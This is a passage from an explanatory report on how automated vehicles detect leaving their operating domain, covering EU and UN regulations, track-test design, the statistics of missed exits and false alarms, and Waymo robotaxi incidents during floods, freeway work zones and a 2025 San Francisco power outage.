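| Sudden exit | request as soon as the system detects it | MRM at the boundary |
| Time before an MRM | at least 10 s, except after a severe failure | no minimum |
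| Braking in an MRM | aim for at most 4 m/s² | aim for at most 4 m/s² |
| Driving on afterwards | after an engine restart | after a self-check or an operator confirms that the cause has gone |

The last row matters most for false alarms. If a driverless vehicle stops because its monitor misclassified low sun as fog, it can drive on once its own checks clear the alarm. Otherwise it has to wait for an operator, and the wait could be long if many vehicles call at once. An amendment that took effect on 24 March 2026 mainly concerns automated parking, according to ERTICO's *New EU rules for automated valet parking*.

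### The UN regulation of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle-rules forum adopted a regulation for driving systems that need no driver. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists it as No. 185. The regulation covers cars, buses, trucks and some light vehicles. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes it as based on a safety management system and a safety case, which is the manufacturer's documented argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

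The regulation does not take effect as soon as it is adopted. According to a United Nations notice (2026), it will apply only in countries that have neither objected nor chosen to wait. Regulation 157 took seven months to take effect, from June 2020 to January 2021. On the same timetable, the new regulation would take effect in January 2027. Autonomous Vehicle International expected it to take effect in about a month, which seems too early.

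The forum also adopted a companion text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which countries can build into their own vehicle standards. In *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Bennett Jones expects Canada to update its standards in the coming years.

### How a boundary test runs

In 2018, the US road-safety agency NHTSA published a framework for designing such tests. Each test combined a maneuver, a set of ODD conditions, the objects and events the vehicle has to respond to, and possible failures. The framework was a research report, so carmakers did not have to pass the tests. The EU regulation later made a similar method part of type approval, the official check that a vehicle model needs before sale. Manufacturers list what the vehicle may meet in its ODD and match each event with a response. If the vehicle ahead brakes, for example, the automated vehicle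 should follow, slow down or stop. The regulation's example tables include pedestrians, animals, debris and traffic signs, but no exit from the ODD.

Regulation 157 allows testers to create an exit by artificially bringing the car to the limits of its operating range, for example through environmental conditions. They may also alter its map data, but they must document the change, and it must not distort the result.

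Suppose testers want to check a planned exit at 130 km/h. They edit the map so that the permitted road ends in two kilometers, switch the system on and tell the test driver not to respond. The car passes if

- it requests a handover at least 524 meters before the end, assuming it keeps its speed until the MRM;
- the request uses a visual signal and also a sound or vibration, and becomes more urgent within four seconds;
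- the MRM starts no earlier than ten seconds after the request and aims for at most 4 m/s²;
- the car stands still, with its hazard lights on, before the road ends.

To test an unplanned exit, the testers could turn on sprinklers and raise the rain from 2 to 15 millimeters an hour, past a declared limit of 10. They can measure the delay between the rain passing the limit and the request, but the clause on unplanned events sets no maximum, so they have to judge the delay by the general duty to avoid unreasonable risk.

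The authority chooses the speeds and other settings and records them so that others can repeat the test. Neither the general rules for these tests nor the EU regulation sets a number of repetitions, though the EU regulation requires "sufficient test coverage". The EU's minimum list of tests includes lane keeping, cut-ins, parking and toll stations, but no exit from the ODD. Elsewhere, both regulations give reaching the ODD boundary as an example of the critical scenarios that authorities must check, but they largely let the authorities decide how to check them.

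### What a staged exit leaves out

A staged exit shows that the car can respond correctly to an exit of that kind. It is good evidence about the fallback, since a car that brakes too hard or fails to turn on its hazard lights will probably do so every time, but it is weak evidence about the monitor. If the monitor catches three staged exits out of three, its true miss rate could still be as high as 63%, by the same calculation that gave about 300 exits for a claim of 1%. After ten out of ten, it could still be as high as 26%. These upper limits apply only to exits like the staged ones, and the manufacturer has to cover all other conditions in the documents it submits.

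False alarms get even less testing. Both regulations include a lane-keeping test of at least five minutes, though for faster systems Regulation 157 requires only a sufficient length. A car that raises no false alarms in five minutes could still raise up to 36 an hour.

The EU regulation requires tests to confirm that the vehicle does not disrupt traffic, for example by "blocking the lane because of too many MRMs", but it does not define "too many". Another required test covers a different kind of false alarm, in which the vehicle brakes for something it could safely drive over, such as a manhole lid or a small branch. The vehicle must not brake harder than 5 m/s² in these cases. This test covers emergency braking, and a needless MRM at 4 m/s² would stay under the limit.

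Neither Regulation 157's rules on handovers nor the EU's performance requirements and tests set a numerical limit on false alarms or needless stops. The nearest figure is an indicative target of 10<sup>−7</sup> deaths per hour of operation, given in a footnote to the EU regulation. It covers deaths from all causes together, so a vehicle that stops needlessly several times a day could meet it, provided the stops rarely cause deaths.

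The requirements also omit availability. Regulation 157 tests take place in conditions that allow the system to switch on, and the EU regulation leaves out scenarios outside the declared ODD. A manufacturer that excludes all rain therefore faces fewer tests than one that permits 10 millimeters an hour, and it would not be penalized even if its car were unusable for a third of the winter.

### What operators must record and report

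Both regulations require a recorder in the vehicle. Under Regulation 157, it stores the time of each activation and deactivation, each handover request with its cause, and each MRM. The EU regulation also requires it to store the location. An authority with access to these records could get the alarm rate, which the track tests cannot provide, by dividing the number of requests or MRMs by the hours of automated driving. Access depends on national law.

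The records could not show how many alarms were false, because an entry for an "unplanned event" means only that the monitor reported one. A missed exit leaves no entry unless something else happens, such as a collision. The clock may also be off by a second, during which a vehicle travels 36 meters at 130 km/h.

Manufacturers must report critical incidents such as collisions to the authorities. The draft of the 2026 UN regulation also required reports of failures to reach a "mitigated risk condition" (the stopped state) when one was necessary. SAE's *ADS* (2026), which proposes rewording this item, points out that the draft required no report when a vehicle stopped in an unsafe place or came into conflict with other traffic on the way. For example, this item would not have covered a car that stopped just past a crest in heavy spray. A needless stop would not fall under it either.

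California already collects disengagement reports. On 28 April 2026, its Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new rules that allow automated trucks over 10,000 pounds on the state's roads. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) calls the rules the most significant update since the state first permitted driverless testing and deployment in 2018. Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026) describes stricter requirements for permits, safety cases and reporting for all manufacturers. Robotaxi companies must still meet the separate requirements of the state's Public Utilities Commission.

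*Driverless cars can now get citations* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that police can now cite a company for a driverless car's moving violation, and that local officials can restrict driverless vehicles' access to certain areas during emergencies. The emergency-response provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*.

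An emergency closure is an unusual exit for a monitor because the road and the weather stay the same. The car's sensors may detect nothing, so the car depends on a message. If the message took two minutes to arrive, a car at 40 km/h would travel another 1.3 kilometers. The usual fallback of stopping could also be wrong here, because a stopped car may block the fire engines the closure was meant to help. The car therefore needs a fallback that drives it out of the area.

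### Counts without a denominator

A count of incidents is hard to interpret without knowing how often the incident could have happened. Suppose one operator reports five failed MRMs and another reports 20. If the first attempted 50 and the second 2,000, the failure rates are 10% and 1%, so the second operator's system is less likely to fail on a given attempt. The table lists the denominators needed to interpret several of these counts.

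| Count | Denominator it needs |
|---|---|
| MRMs that failed | MRMs attempted |
| Vehicles stuck on the road | hours of automated driving |
| Exits the monitor missed | all exits, including those nobody noticed |
| Police citations | hours of automated driving that police could observe |
| Disengagements | distance driven, by type of road and weather |

California's disengagement counts can be divided by the miles driven, but companies report those miles per vehicle and month, without a breakdown by type of road. A company that moves its test cars from city streets to quiet suburbs can therefore lower its rate without changing the software. A count of stuck vehicles would come closer to measuring needless stops, but it would mix them with justified stops and breakdowns. It would also miss a car that stopped needlessly and drove on after 30 seconds.

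The missed-exit rate is the hardest to calculate. Operators know how many hours their vehicles drove, but they need the independent checks described earlier to count all exits.

### Fixed limits or the manufacturer's own argument

A limit on needless stops would be much easier to check than a limit on deaths. Supporting a claim of fewer than 10<sup>−7</sup> deaths an hour would take about 30 million hours of driving without a death, or more than eight years for 1,000 vehicles driving ten hours a day. Regulators could derive a limit on stops from the same target. If one needless stop in ten million killed someone, and needless stops were allowed to cause a tenth of the permitted deaths, the limit would be 0.1 needless stops an hour, which 30 hours of driving without one would support. Both assumptions are invented, and a regulator would have to estimate the risk of a needless stop from real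 traffic. A common limit would also protect the drivers behind, who bear much of the risk and have no say in where a company sets its alarm threshold.

But a limit on false alarms alone would push manufacturers toward more missed exits, because the easiest way to meet it is to raise the alarm threshold. Missed exits are harder to see than false alarms because they leave few traces in any record. Manufacturers could also meet the limit on paper by narrowing the ODD. If the specification excludes all rain, every alarm in drizzle is correct by definition, although passengers are stranded just as often. A single limit would also not account for needless stops being more harmful on some roads than on others.

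The 2026 UN regulation leaves more to the manufacturer. In a session report quoted by GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the drafting group says the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management. A company can therefore justify different thresholds for different roads and fallbacks, but the outcome depends on how well the authority can challenge its argument. In FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation's advocacy director calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework.

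Regulators could also combine the two approaches. The EU regulation already obliges manufacturers to define their own acceptance criteria and lets authorities inspect them. An authority could require these criteria to include a maximum rate of needless stops per hour and a maximum share of missed exits, each for a stated kind of road. Once the vehicles are in service, it could check the rate of needless stops against data from their recorders. Manufacturers would still choose the trade-off, but they would have to state it in figures that the authority could hold them to.

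## Robotaxi incidents: missed exits, needless stops and suspended service

Officials can stage a few domain exits on a test track, but robotaxis meet many unplanned ones. Waymo, the Alphabet-owned company that leads the US robotaxi market, has had three well-documented series of incidents since December 2025, on flooded streets, in freeway work zones and during a power outage. To judge the monitor in each case, an evaluator has to establish whether the car had left its domain and whether it failed to notice the problem, chose the wrong response or acted too late.

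Much of the evidence comes from recall reports, which companies file with the US road-safety agency NHTSA when they find a safety defect. Waymo owns its cars, so it carries out a recall by changing the software, or the rules for when and where the cars drive, without sending them to a workshop.

### A flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a 40 mph (64 km/h) road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and drove on at reduced speed. The road was in San Antonio, Texas, and Waymo later called it impassable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*.

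The car detected the hazard but responded wrongly. Waymo described the defect as a tendency to slow down but not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads. Slowing helps with hazards that depend on speed, such as fog, but water too deep for a car at 64 km/h is usually also too deep at 30 km/h. Stopping from 64 km/h at 4 m/s² takes about 40 meters, plus 36 meters if the monitor takes two seconds to react. The recall report does not state how far away the car detected the water, so it is unclear whether the car had room to stop.

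The car was outside its reliable domain, but it may have been inside its ODD. On the same day, Waymo first responded by narrowing the cars' approved scope of operation with weather controls and map changes. Before that, the scope had probably permitted driving on that road in that weather. After the change, a car there in the same weather would be outside its ODD, although its software would still respond to water as before. Scoring the monitor against the written specification could therefore give a different missed-exit rate before and after the change.

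The recall covered 3,791 cars. In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that the final remedy was still in development and required Waymo to describe it in an amended report. Until the remedy was ready, the main protection was to keep cars away from water, which required Waymo to know in advance where the water would be.

### Storms in Atlanta and San Francisco

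A month after the San Antonio incident, streets in Atlanta flooded before the National Weather Service had issued a flash-flood advisory. Waymo told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that such alerts are only one input to its weather monitoring. One passenger, a videographer for the newspaper, got stuck three times, and her account suggests a different failure each time. Her trip took two and a half hours instead of the usual 20 minutes.

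- The car tried to pull over for safety and drove into a flooded church parking lot, and a customer service agent had to reverse it out. The alarm was probably correct, but the fallback took the car into the hazard.
- About 15 minutes later, the car drove into a flooded road at normal speed. It stopped there for five to ten minutes before it drove out. Either it did not detect the water or it misjudged the depth.
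- Under a bridge, the car chose the lane with more water, while other cars were getting through more easily in the next lane. An agent had to reverse it out again.

A passenger cannot see what the car detected, so this classification is tentative. Waymo told the newspaper that her car did not need a tow and that only one car in Atlanta needed recovery that day. A count of recovered cars would leave out all three of her stops. Waymo did not answer the newspaper's question about how a car would respond to flooding that the weather had not caused, such as a burst water main. Rules based on forecasts do not protect against that kind of exit.

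Waymo suspended service in six US cities after that week's storms, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026).

On 18 November, a storm brought 58.7 millimeters of rain to central San Francisco, the most for that date since 1918. Infobae reports that Waymo had tracked the storm for hours and reduced its fleet beforehand. Waymo paused service at around 11 am, but at least five cars got stuck on flooded streets, according to the mayor. One passenger waited half an hour at a flooded junction before Waymo staff remotely moved her car to the right-hand lane.

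It is unclear from the news reports whether these cars drove into deep water and stalled or stopped short of it as a precaution. The first would be a missed exit and the second a correct alarm, though the stopped car would still block the road. The two look the same in a photograph. One of the cars had stopped in the shallower lane of its junction, which is consistent with a precaution, and CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* describes another as disabled. The vehicle logs would show what happened, but they are not public.

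### Freeway work zones

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. The table lists the incidents that Waymo or the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) described in 2026. The first three come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and the last two from the Associated Press (2026) and CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

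| Date | Place | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | Phoenix | One car drove past ramp-closure signs into a planned work zone |
| 19 April | Phoenix | Five cars did the same |
| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes |
| 5 November | US 101 near Burlingame | Three cars entered an active work zone |
| 6 November | Interstate 280, San Francisco | One car tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic |

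In Phoenix, the cars did not recognize the signs. For the Bay Area incidents, Waymo said the driving system had failed to recognize the construction zone "and/or" had wrongly given priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. A better monitor would help in the first case, because a car that does not recognize a work zone has missed an exit from its operating domain. In the second case, where the car recognizes the cones but drives between them to avoid something else, the fault is in its choice of path, and a better monitor would help only if its alarm could override that choice. Waymo did not report how many of the seven cars belonged to each group.

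The Phoenix closures were planned, so the cars could have received notice of them long before they reached the ramp. Waymo later changed its operations to better identify planned work zones.

Waymo restricted freeway driving on 19 May, decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 cars and began installing new software on 16 June. The software recognizes work zones better, gives them a higher priority and slows the car when it may be in one. Slowing down on uncertain evidence is a graded response, and a sensible one here because workers may be standing close to the lane. Waymo also let remote assistants do more for a car that has already entered a work zone. Cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, though press reports give July.

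The next incursion that the DMV cited came on 5 November, 133 days later. This gap is weak evidence that the new software helped, because Waymo had offered freeway rides for about five months before the first incursion in its recall report. Freeway hours for each period would make the comparison more informative, but Waymo does not report them in these documents. The incursions also involved 16 cars on only four days, so the effective sample size is closer to four than to 16.

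The June software repair may not have covered the 6 November incident on Interstate 280. It improved the response to emergency vehicles when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone. News reports of the incident describe a traffic break, in which patrol cars slow all the traffic behind them, and mention no construction.

On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from carrying passengers or testing driverless cars on California's freeways, calling the operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". The restriction covers its deployment and driverless-testing permits, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo replied that the encounters on US 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. It also paused freeway rides in its other markets.

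The DMV will lift the restriction once Waymo demonstrates "effective corrective actions", but it has published no numerical target. By the earlier calculation, Waymo's cars would need to encounter about 300 independent work zones without entering any to show, with 95% confidence, that they enter at most 1% of those they encounter. Waymo plans to continue testing with specialists behind the wheel. If the specialists record every work zone, including those the car handles well, the tests could provide the total number encountered, which the incident reports lack.

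### The power outage of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. In some cases, a car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may cross and waits for an answer.

It is unclear whether the outage took the cars outside their operating domain. Waymo had designed them to handle dark signals, and they crossed more than 7,000 that day. But a request for confirmation works like an alarm, because the car sends one when its confidence is too low to continue. The outage caused many cars to send these requests at about the same time, which is the case the earlier queue model describes.

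The table draws on the account Waymo (2026) filed with California's Public Utilities Commission, the city's reply in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), and a text message in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | First signals go dark, and the cars cross them without notable trouble |
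| About 3:00 pm | Waymo starts to return cars to depots because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5:00 pm | Confirmation requests rise far above the usual number, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 pm | The city dispatches an ambulance, which a stopped Waymo car delays by 40 minutes |
| 5:46 pm | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive about a car that is blocking a fire truck |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends rides |
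| 6:00–8:00 pm | The city receives its largest number of reports about stopped cars |

Waymo's staff suspended the service almost an hour after the surge began. This stopped new rides, but cars already on the road still had to park or drive to a depot, which probably explains why the reports peaked after the suspension.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. That would be one long stop per car every 5.7 hours if every car had driven for all 11 hours, but the true rate was higher because many were there for only part of the time. In more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. In the rest, workers or first responders had to retrieve it.

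Those figures do not show how many stops were needless. They include cars that waited in ordinary congestion, and Waymo notes that it can't always determine whether a car needed assistance unless an expert reviews the stop. Waymo also gave no figure for a normal Saturday to compare with, so the number of stops the outage added can't be calculated from its figures. If every long stop had happened at a different dark signal, fewer than a quarter of the 7,000 crossings would have involved one.

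The most useful missing figure is how often an assistant told a car not to cross when the car was otherwise ready to go. A rate near zero would mean that nearly all the requests were false alarms, while a high rate would mean that the assistants were preventing dangerous crossings and that the long waits were partly necessary.

In response, Waymo now alerts its staff when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly increase, so that they can act sooner. It can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product management, told a city hearing that cars in such a region would not need to contact an assistant at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

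The second change in effect raises the alarm threshold inside the marked region. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes a check. Suppose cars had asked about every crossing and assistants had stopped one dangerous crossing in every 1,000. Without the check, an outage with 7,000 crossings would include about seven dangerous ones. If the rate is instead one in a million, removing the check adds almost no danger. Waymo has presumably looked at its records of past requests, but it has not published the result.

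Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the outage appeared to be an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. His assessment is fair for the software that drove the cars through the intersections, but evaluators also have to test any fallback that depends on a shared team of people. A test of one car at one dark signal would not have revealed the problem.

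Waymo may not be the only operator whose robotaxis have stopped for a common cause. Semafor reported that at least a hundred Baidu robotaxis stopped abruptly in traffic in a Chinese city in April 2026. It gave no cause, which could have been alarms, a network failure or something else.

### Blocked ambulances and fire trucks

San Francisco's records from the outage are the most detailed public account of how stopped robotaxis affected other people. The city's transport agency found 42 incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, Waymo cars blocked public transit vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes.

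Three incidents affected the fire department. At the burning substation, firefighters had to move a Waymo car before more units could arrive. Another car delayed the ambulance listed in the table. A third blocked a street near a fire in Chinatown after the city had sent messages at 5:32 and 5:37 pm telling operators to keep their cars away. This may have been a missed exit from an area officials had closed, or the car may have been stuck there before the first message arrived. At 5:53 pm, a dispatcher who wanted the car moved was still on hold with Waymo.

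Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent most of the two hours and 36 minutes on hold. One person was on the line for 53 minutes. The dispatchers were already handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day, nearly all of them unrelated to automated vehicles. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that Waymo told the hearing it had performed badly. It also describes a video from Austin, Texas, of a Waymo car blocking a street while first responders were trying to reach a mass shooting.

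Three hindered emergency responses among 1,593 long stops is about one in 530. The true share was probably higher, because the city considers its incident count incomplete and many of the stops were ordinary waits in traffic. This figure does not apply to a normal evening, because the outage increased the number of emergencies. The fire department received 58% more calls than usual over 24 hours.

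None of these records attributes a crash to a needless stop. California collects collision data from robotaxi companies, and Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*, a third-party compilation, gives 7.1 collisions per 100,000 Waymo trips for the last quarter of 2025. That figure does not separate out collisions that followed a needless stop. The crash risk of a needless stop, which the earlier break-even calculation depends on, has therefore still not been measured for robotaxis. An evaluator who counted only crashes would also miss any harm from delaying the ambulance.

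The harm depends heavily on where a car stops. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who works on automated driving, has argued for four years that SAE's definition of a minimal-risk condition needs a minimum standard. His *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* suggests that a car that simply pauses in an active lane to wait for help, in a way a human driver would not, may belong at Level 3. Under a stricter definition, many of the stops in the outage would count as failed fallbacks, even though the cars drove on by themselves a few minutes later.

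### Fleet pauses as a monitor run by people

Waymo's staff act as an operating-domain monitor for a whole city when they decide whether to suspend service. They use forecasts, requests for help and reports from the street to judge whether conditions are still acceptable. Evaluators can ask the same questions about these decisions as about those of an on-board monitor.

| Pause | What prompted it | When it began | Where |
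|---|---|---|---|
| 20 December 2025 | Surge in confirmation requests | About 55 minutes into the surge | San Francisco |
| 19 May 2026 | Seven cars in work zones | The next day | Freeways |
| Late May 2026 | Flooded streets | After cars had got stuck | Six cities |
| 18 November 2026 | Storm | During the storm, with a reduced fleet | Bay Area |
| 23 November 2026 | Forecast of storms | 4 am, ahead of the expected storms | Bay Area |

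Only the last of these pauses came before the hazard. San Francisco was expecting heavy rain and unusually high tides, and the mayor had discussed the forecast with Waymo for several days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*. Waymo gave no return date and planned to resume service gradually as the weather improved.

Pausing service has a large advantage over an on-board alarm because cars already in a depot don't need a fallback, so they don't stop in traffic lanes or queue for remote assistance. This makes a pause a good response to causes that affect the whole fleet, such as a regional storm or blackout. It also clears the streets for emergency crews, which Waymo gave as a reason for the November pause.

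Suspending service does not help when local conditions suddenly take a car outside its operating domain, as with the flooding in Atlanta that came before the official advisory. It also does not remove every car from the road. Infobae reported that some empty Waymo cars drove to charging stations during the night after the storm of 18 November.

The pause also stops cars that would have driven without trouble. Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week, or about 3,000 an hour, across all its cities, but it has not reported how many are in the Bay Area. Suppose a one-day pause there cancels 10,000 trips and prevents five cars from getting stuck, the number the mayor gave for 18 November. That is 2,000 lost trips for each stuck car prevented. The pause may be worthwhile if one of the cars would have floated away with a passenger inside, but may not be if all five would have blocked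 a lane for ten minutes.

Such pauses barely affect published availability figures. According to Robotaxi Tracker, Waymo fulfilled 95.5% of California trip requests in the quarter that included the outage, slightly more than the 95.3% of the quarter before. Waymo received 3.9 million requests that quarter, or about 42,000 a day, so even a full day without service statewide would have affected only about 1% of them. People who see in the app that service has stopped may also never send a request, and those lost trips are not counted as unfulfilled. A better measure would be the hours of service withdrawn multiplied by the usual number of trips per hour at those times.

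A count of trips would also leave out the time passengers lose to freeway restrictions. A 20-kilometer trip would take 12 minutes on a freeway at 100 km/h and 34 minutes on city streets at 35 km/h, but it would count as fulfilled either way. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* points out that the change can also affect the price, so some passengers will switch to a car with a human driver.

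It is hard to tell whether a pause was a false alarm. If Waymo stops for a storm and no street floods, the pause was unnecessary in hindsight, but if some streets flood, nobody knows whether the cars would have avoided them. Operators could get a rough answer by checking how many of the routes their cars drove on a similar day included streets that later flooded. They could also send cars out with specialists behind the wheel, at least in moderate rain, and record what the monitor does at each flooded street.

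### What incident reports leave out

Five stuck cars are little evidence of how well the monitor worked that morning, because nobody has reported how many cars met deep water and avoided it. Recall reports have the same gap, because they describe what went wrong and don't count the cars that stopped in time.

Exits from the operating domain that cause no trouble go unreported, and incidents in busy places are more likely to become public. The video from Interstate 280 spread widely within days, and the DMV's decision followed within a week. It is hard to know whether a similar incident on an empty freeway would have had the same result.

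Public records can differ greatly from a company's logs. For the outage, the city recorded 42 incidents, while Waymo logged 1,593 long stops over a slightly different period, about 38 times as many. The ratio is not an error rate, because many of those stops bothered nobody and a quarter of the city's reports involved several cars. But an evaluator who relied only on the city's records would not have known that there were more than a thousand stops.

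Summaries can also confuse the number of events with the number of cars. The hearing summary from SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the 1,593 events involved at most 829 cars.

No operator appears to publish its monitor's missed-exit or false-alarm rate. Waymo publishes comparisons of its crash rates with those of human drivers. The Los Angeles Times cites company data over 170 million miles, in which Waymo was 13 times safer in crashes that involved pedestrians. Such figures are valuable, but they reflect the combined effect of the driving system, the monitor and the company's decisions about where to drive. A company with a poor monitor could still have a good crash record if its cars rarely met floods or work zones, and that record might not hold if it expanded into a rainier city.

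Waymo keeps some of the relevant data confidential. At a public meeting in January 2026, it declined to tell regulators how many of its cars had stopped, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It disclosed the number later that month but maintained that its regular quarterly data on stops should stay confidential. At the hearing in March, it declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars or say how long stopped cars had blocked traffic. Without the length and location of each stop, the city cannot work out whether most of the delay came from the 63 cars that someone had to retrieve or from the many that eventually drove on.
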